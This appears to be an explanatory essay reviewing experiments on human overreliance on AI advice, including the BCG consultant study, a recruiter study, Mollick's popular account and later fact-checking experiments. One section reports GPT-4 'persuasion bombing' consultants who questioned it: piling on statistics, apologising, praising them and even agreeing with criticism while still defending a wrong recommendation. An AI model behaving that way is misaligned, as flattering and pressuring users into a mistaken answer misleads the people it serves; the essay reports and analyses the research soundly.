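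*Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators* (Harvard Business School working paper 26-036, 2025) sorts consultants by how they divided the work with GPT-4. Centaurs kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for selected parts. One consultant described in the 2023 appendix, for instance, chose a brand himself, then gave GPT-4 his reasons so it could draft the memo. Cyborgs worked with GPT-4 throughout, questioning and revising its output. Self-automators handed the work over to it. According to MIT Sloan, 60% were cyborgs, 14% centaurs and 27% self-automators (the total is 101% because of rounding).

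The self-automators best fit the description "asleep at the wheel." They would account for the whole fall in accuracy if they chose the wrong brand about 87% of the time and everyone else was wrong only as often as the control group.

In practice, the errors were probably more spread out. In an article for Fortune (2026), the researchers write that centaurs avoided being misled by GPT-4, but that cyborgs sometimes accepted wrong answers even after asking it to check its work. Cyborgs were also the largest group, so even a modest rise in their error rate would have raised the total a lot.

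Consultants chose their own way of working, and those who did the analysis themselves may simply have been better at it. The results therefore don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Testing for that effect would require randomly assigning people to each way of working.

### Checking the AI and being persuaded by it

Randazzo's other paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (Harvard Business School working paper 26-021, 2025), offers an explanation other than laziness. It concerns 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's answers on the Kleding case. The researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Walsh describes this work in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

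When consultants asked for clarification or justification, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. If they kept pushing, it apologised, praised their input and promised to be more careful, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport. In some replies, it explicitly agreed with the consultant's criticism but still defended the recommendation.

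This would produce overreliance in a different way from falling asleep at the wheel, because these consultants did check and may then have given up a correct doubt. Paying people to be more careful could help when they don't check, but here it might only prolong the conversation with GPT-4. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat, which in this task would have meant going back to the spreadsheet and the interview notes.

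Persuasion is unlikely to explain all the errors, because arguing with GPT-4 takes time and consultants who used it finished sooner on average. The two explanations may apply to different people, with self-automators not checking GPT-4's answer and some cyborgs challenging it but being persuaded.

Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but doesn't report how many of the 72 consultants changed their minds or chose the wrong brand. The researchers selected these consultants because they had tried to check the AI, so there is no randomised comparison with people who hadn't. The best test would be to give some consultants a model that defends its answer and others a model that lists the weaknesses in its answer, then compare how many in each group choose the right brand.

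Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the case has a "correct" answer and suggests that a student might reasonably defend a different one. That is a fair worry about business cases in general, but 84.5% of the consultants working alone chose the intended brand from the three options, so it was at least the answer that trained people usually reached from the evidence.

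Downes also objects that the experiment used GPT-4 from 2023, now several generations old. A current model may well combine the spreadsheet and the interviews correctly, in which case Kleding would now be inside the frontier. The journal version of "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" acknowledges that a new model can move any given task inside, but it reports no rerun of the case on one. Its percentages therefore describe how consultants coped with GPT-4's mistake in 2023, and a new test of overreliance would need a case that current models still get wrong.

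## How the two studies are cited together, and what later experiments add

### What the BCG researchers cite the recruiter study for

The BCG researchers cited the recruiter study from the start, but their reason for citing it has changed. The 2023 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites it once, in the discussion section, to support advice to keep putting in effort and using expert judgment when working with AI, not a claim about what the consultants did. In the next sentence, the researchers write that consultants who did badly "tended to blindly adopt" GPT-4's output, but for that they cite Lebovitz and colleagues (2022), who studied professionals using AI for medical diagnosis. The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" doesn't appear in the main text.

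The 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites the recruiter study three times. The introduction cites it for the idea that workers may not see AI's limits and may rely on AI too much. A page later, the paper says that consultants relied on GPT-4 too much when the work needed closer human supervision. It supports this with the recruiter study, the theoretical paper by Athey and colleagues, and a study of restaurant inspections by Glaeser and colleagues. In the discussion, the paper says that workers who don't know where AI fails may do worse by relying on it too much, and calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". It adds that GPT-4's persuasiveness makes the risk greater.

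The main text no longer includes the unsupported sentence about blind adoption, but the new wording relies more on the recruiter study. The earlier wording cited that study to support a recommendation, while the new wording uses its term for what may have gone wrong.

The name doesn't fit perfectly, because Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, while the 2026 article describes workers who don't know which tasks the AI does badly. The remedies also differ, since a list of the tasks GPT-4 does badly would help people who misjudge it but would do less for people who know the risk and accept it.

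The researchers also write that these losses can emerge when AI does exceptionally well on "adjacent tasks". Their experiment doesn't test whether success on one task makes people careless on the next. The consultants who worked on Kleding were a separate group from those who did the 18 product-development tasks, and they did their practice case without AI, so any trust they had in GPT-4 came from elsewhere or from using it on Kleding itself.

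### Mollick's account

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor and co-author of the BCG study, discussed the two experiments together for a general audience in his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024). In an adapted extract, *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, he reports the BCG accuracy figures correctly. He then uses the recruiter study to explain them, but several of his claims about the recruiters go beyond the data.

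The clearest error is Mollick's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with "no AI at all". In Dell'Acqua's tables, recruiters with the 85% AI were right about 2 percentage points more often than the control group. That gain could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows for a loss of at most about 0.6 points. Mollick also compares them with recruiters who had low-quality AI. Results on the 10-point scale give that comparison some support, but the share of correct decisions gives it little.

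Mollick also writes that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé. They did spend less time than recruiters with the 75% AI, but not measurably less than recruiters without AI, and the difference in clicks could be chance. He says they "blindly followed" the AI's recommendations, but they rejected about a quarter of them. He adds that these recruiters missed some brilliant applicants, but Dell'Acqua reports only how many decisions they got right overall, not how many strong candidates they turned down.

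The claim that they didn't improve over time doesn't match the tables. The 85% AI group went from 72.8% correct in the first half of the scored applications to 76.3% in the second, a slightly larger rise than the 75% AI group's. The control group improved too, so some of the rise may have come from practice or easier applications. Mollick probably relied on Dell'Acqua's abstract for this claim.

The claim that good AI made recruiters "less skilled in their own judgment" has no data behind it. To detect a loss of skill, Dell'Acqua would have had to take the AI away at the end and compare the groups. He mentions skill loss in his review of earlier research, where he cites Beane's (2019) study of robotic surgery training, but he doesn't report it as one of his own results.

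Mollick concludes that the power of GPT-4 made the consultants more likely to fall asleep at the wheel. The BCG experiment can't show that because it had no group using a weaker AI. In his next sentence, Mollick says the consultants misunderstood the shape of the jagged frontier, which is a different explanation and may well be the better one.

### The Harvard retrospective

The HBS AI Institute's 2026 article about the recruiter study is more careful in some ways. It doesn't claim that the 85% AI was worse than no AI, and it explains that Dell'Acqua wasn't recommending that companies buy worse software. But it calls the results "clear and striking", which is too strong for a borderline difference on one of two measures. It also leaves out how the control group did, so readers don't learn that AI advice improved decisions on average.

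The article repeats the claim about learning more strongly, saying that recruiters with the 75% AI learned its weaknesses and improved their own performance to compensate. The tables don't show this, and recruiters got no feedback on the scored applications, so it's unclear how they would have learned those weaknesses.

The article also raises loss of skill, but only as an opening question about whether a "perfect" partner slowly erodes the skills people need for oversight. The worry is reasonable, but it can't be tested in an hour of screening applications.

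Collins gives a more accurate account. He quotes Mollick's description, calculates each group's accuracy from Dell'Acqua's table, and concludes that recruiters were about equally accurate with no AI, an AI that was 75% accurate, and one that was 85% accurate. He reports separately that the group with the 75% accurate AI did better on the confidence-weighted measure. His one mistake is writing "bad AI" when discussing the 85% accurate AI.

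### Does better advice reduce effort?

Collins also notes that research on statistical prediction often finds that a good algorithm improves people's decisions, but that they still do worse than the algorithm would alone. The BCG researchers cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) for the finding that AI tends to help more with producing ideas and content than with judgments and decisions. Both recruiting and the Kleding case involved judgment, so one would expect modest gains or losses there, and such results don't establish that reduced effort is the cause.

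The best later evidence on effort comes from the true-or-false experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, who use "falling asleep at the wheel" as one name for AI crowding out human effort. American adults judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and an AI based on GPT-4o gave the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web and saw the right answer after every statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance at another $20.

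In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. In the second, about 2,000 people judged 40 each under five arrangements, in random order. In some arrangements they saw the AI's exact probability, and in others a coarser version or only the share of all statements that were true. In two arrangements, the AI decided the cases it was confident about, and people judged only the rest.

When people made all the decisions, seeing the AI's probability cut the time they spent per statement by 3.7 seconds, or about 8%. They were also about 9% less likely to report using an outside source and 11% less likely to click the search link. The time savings were concentrated on statements where the AI was confident. Its advice saved people 7 seconds on statements it rated more than 75% likely to be true, compared with 1 second on those it rated between 25% and 75%.

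People do put in less effort when the AI seems sure, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made people's own information only about 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. The estimated loss was 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false, but those were rare. The researchers assume that time, searches and reported use of sources capture the relevant changes in effort.

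Agarwal and colleagues describe this response as smaller than Dell'Acqua's, which they put at nearly 40%. That figure matches the difference in time between recruiters with the 85% AI and those with the 75% AI, but the difference in clicks was only about 6%. The comparison is also uneven, because the 8% figure compares people who saw the AI's assessments with people who didn't. The nearest equivalent in Dell'Acqua's study is the difference between recruiters with the 85% AI and the control group. Recruiters with that AI spent 7% less time, but the difference was not statistically significant.

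### Why accuracy still rose

Agarwal and colleagues use a function, V(x), to summarise how people respond to AI. The input x is the AI's stated probability that a statement is true, and V(x) is the chance that the person's final answer is correct. V(x) reflects everything that affects the answer, including effort, overconfidence and distrust of the AI.

The same function helps show what Dell'Acqua's theory requires. Suppose x is the probability that a candidate is good and the cost of effort is 0.1. In his model, the recruiter reads the application when x is between 10% and 90%, so V(x) is 100% there. Just above 90%, the recruiter hires without reading, and V(x) drops to 90%. It then rises back to 100% as x approaches 100%. A more accurate AI moves cases out of the middle range, and some of them move to values of x where V(x) is lower.

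Agarwal and colleagues found no such dip. Their participants were right about 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%, and more often when it was more confident in either direction. Their data were consistent with a convex curve, one that never bends downward (p = 0.96). If the curve is convex, better information can't lower average accuracy, because moving cases from the middle towards both ends gains at least as much at one end as it loses at the other.

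They write that Dell'Acqua's results would imply a curve that isn't convex. This reads too much into his results, because V measures the share of correct answers, and his two imperfect AIs did not differ significantly on that measure.

A condition in which the AI gave only three possible probabilities provides another check on whether vaguer advice keeps people attentive. People spent almost exactly as long on each statement as they did with exact probabilities, and they were about equally accurate. This is a weak test, though, because the three levels kept most of the useful information.

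Some other experiments do suggest that less information can help. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who found that a simple recommendation worked better than the AI's full assessment when people had no information the AI lacked. They also cite an earlier study of radiologists, which found that hiding the AI's assessment improved accuracy on some cases. Lower effort is only one possible reason, since the radiologists also gave the AI's assessments too little weight.

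### Which cases to leave to people

| Arrangement in the fact-checking experiment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide, without the AI's assessments | 68.9% |
| People decide, with the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide, with three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its advice | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its advice | 74.9% |

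In the most accurate arrangement, the AI decided cases when its probability estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the uncertain cases in between, where they outperformed it. Most of the benefit came from dividing up the cases this way. Showing people the AI's estimate on their cases added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

Automating the cases the AI usually gets right would also prevent some "falling asleep", since people would no longer have to watch over them. But reduced effort was a minor reason for automating those cases. People did worse than the AI on them mainly because they were too sure of their own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the weight people gave the AI. The recruiters had a similar problem when they overruled good recommendations.

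Agarwal and colleagues then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of statements. The best arrangement would give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with the original AI, and their help would add only 0.4 points to accuracy. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, accuracy would be 83.0%, which is lower than Sol alone but well above the 74.1% estimated for the original AI.

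This result, which seems to contradict the idea that better AI leads to worse decisions, comes from a calculation rather than a new experiment with people. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a 90% probability from Sol just as they did to one from GPT-4o. But someone who knew that Sol was usually right might take less care on every case, including those where its confidence was low. The calculation assumes this doesn't happen, though it is close to what Dell'Acqua was worried about.

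### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Average accuracy can hide the problem the BCG experiment was designed to expose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) report results separately for questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. They gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed them its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each.

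This help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Since the AI got 37.7% of the questions right, those questions account for about two-thirds of the overall gain. People benefited mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers, and there was little sign that they got better at catching its errors.

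Still, the AI's mistakes didn't lower accuracy as GPT-4's did at BCG. One likely reason is that people usually got these questions wrong without help, so their accuracy had less room to fall than that of the BCG consultants, 84.5% of whom chose the right brand unaided. Seeing two competing answers may also have made people more sceptical than a single confident recommendation would. These accuracy figures can't show whether people tried less hard.

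Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions it needed help with. Across their full set of test questions, the AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of items, so perfectly dividing the questions between them could have added almost nine points to the AI's accuracy. The method they actually used added 0.4 points. Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted their AI's probabilities using thousands of statements with known answers, which a company may not have for its own work.

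In another method, the AI split each question into parts, and people answered only the parts it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required searching. It made no difference on tasks about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because the AI broke down the subject of a conversation, which didn't help people judge whether someone in it was being deceptive.
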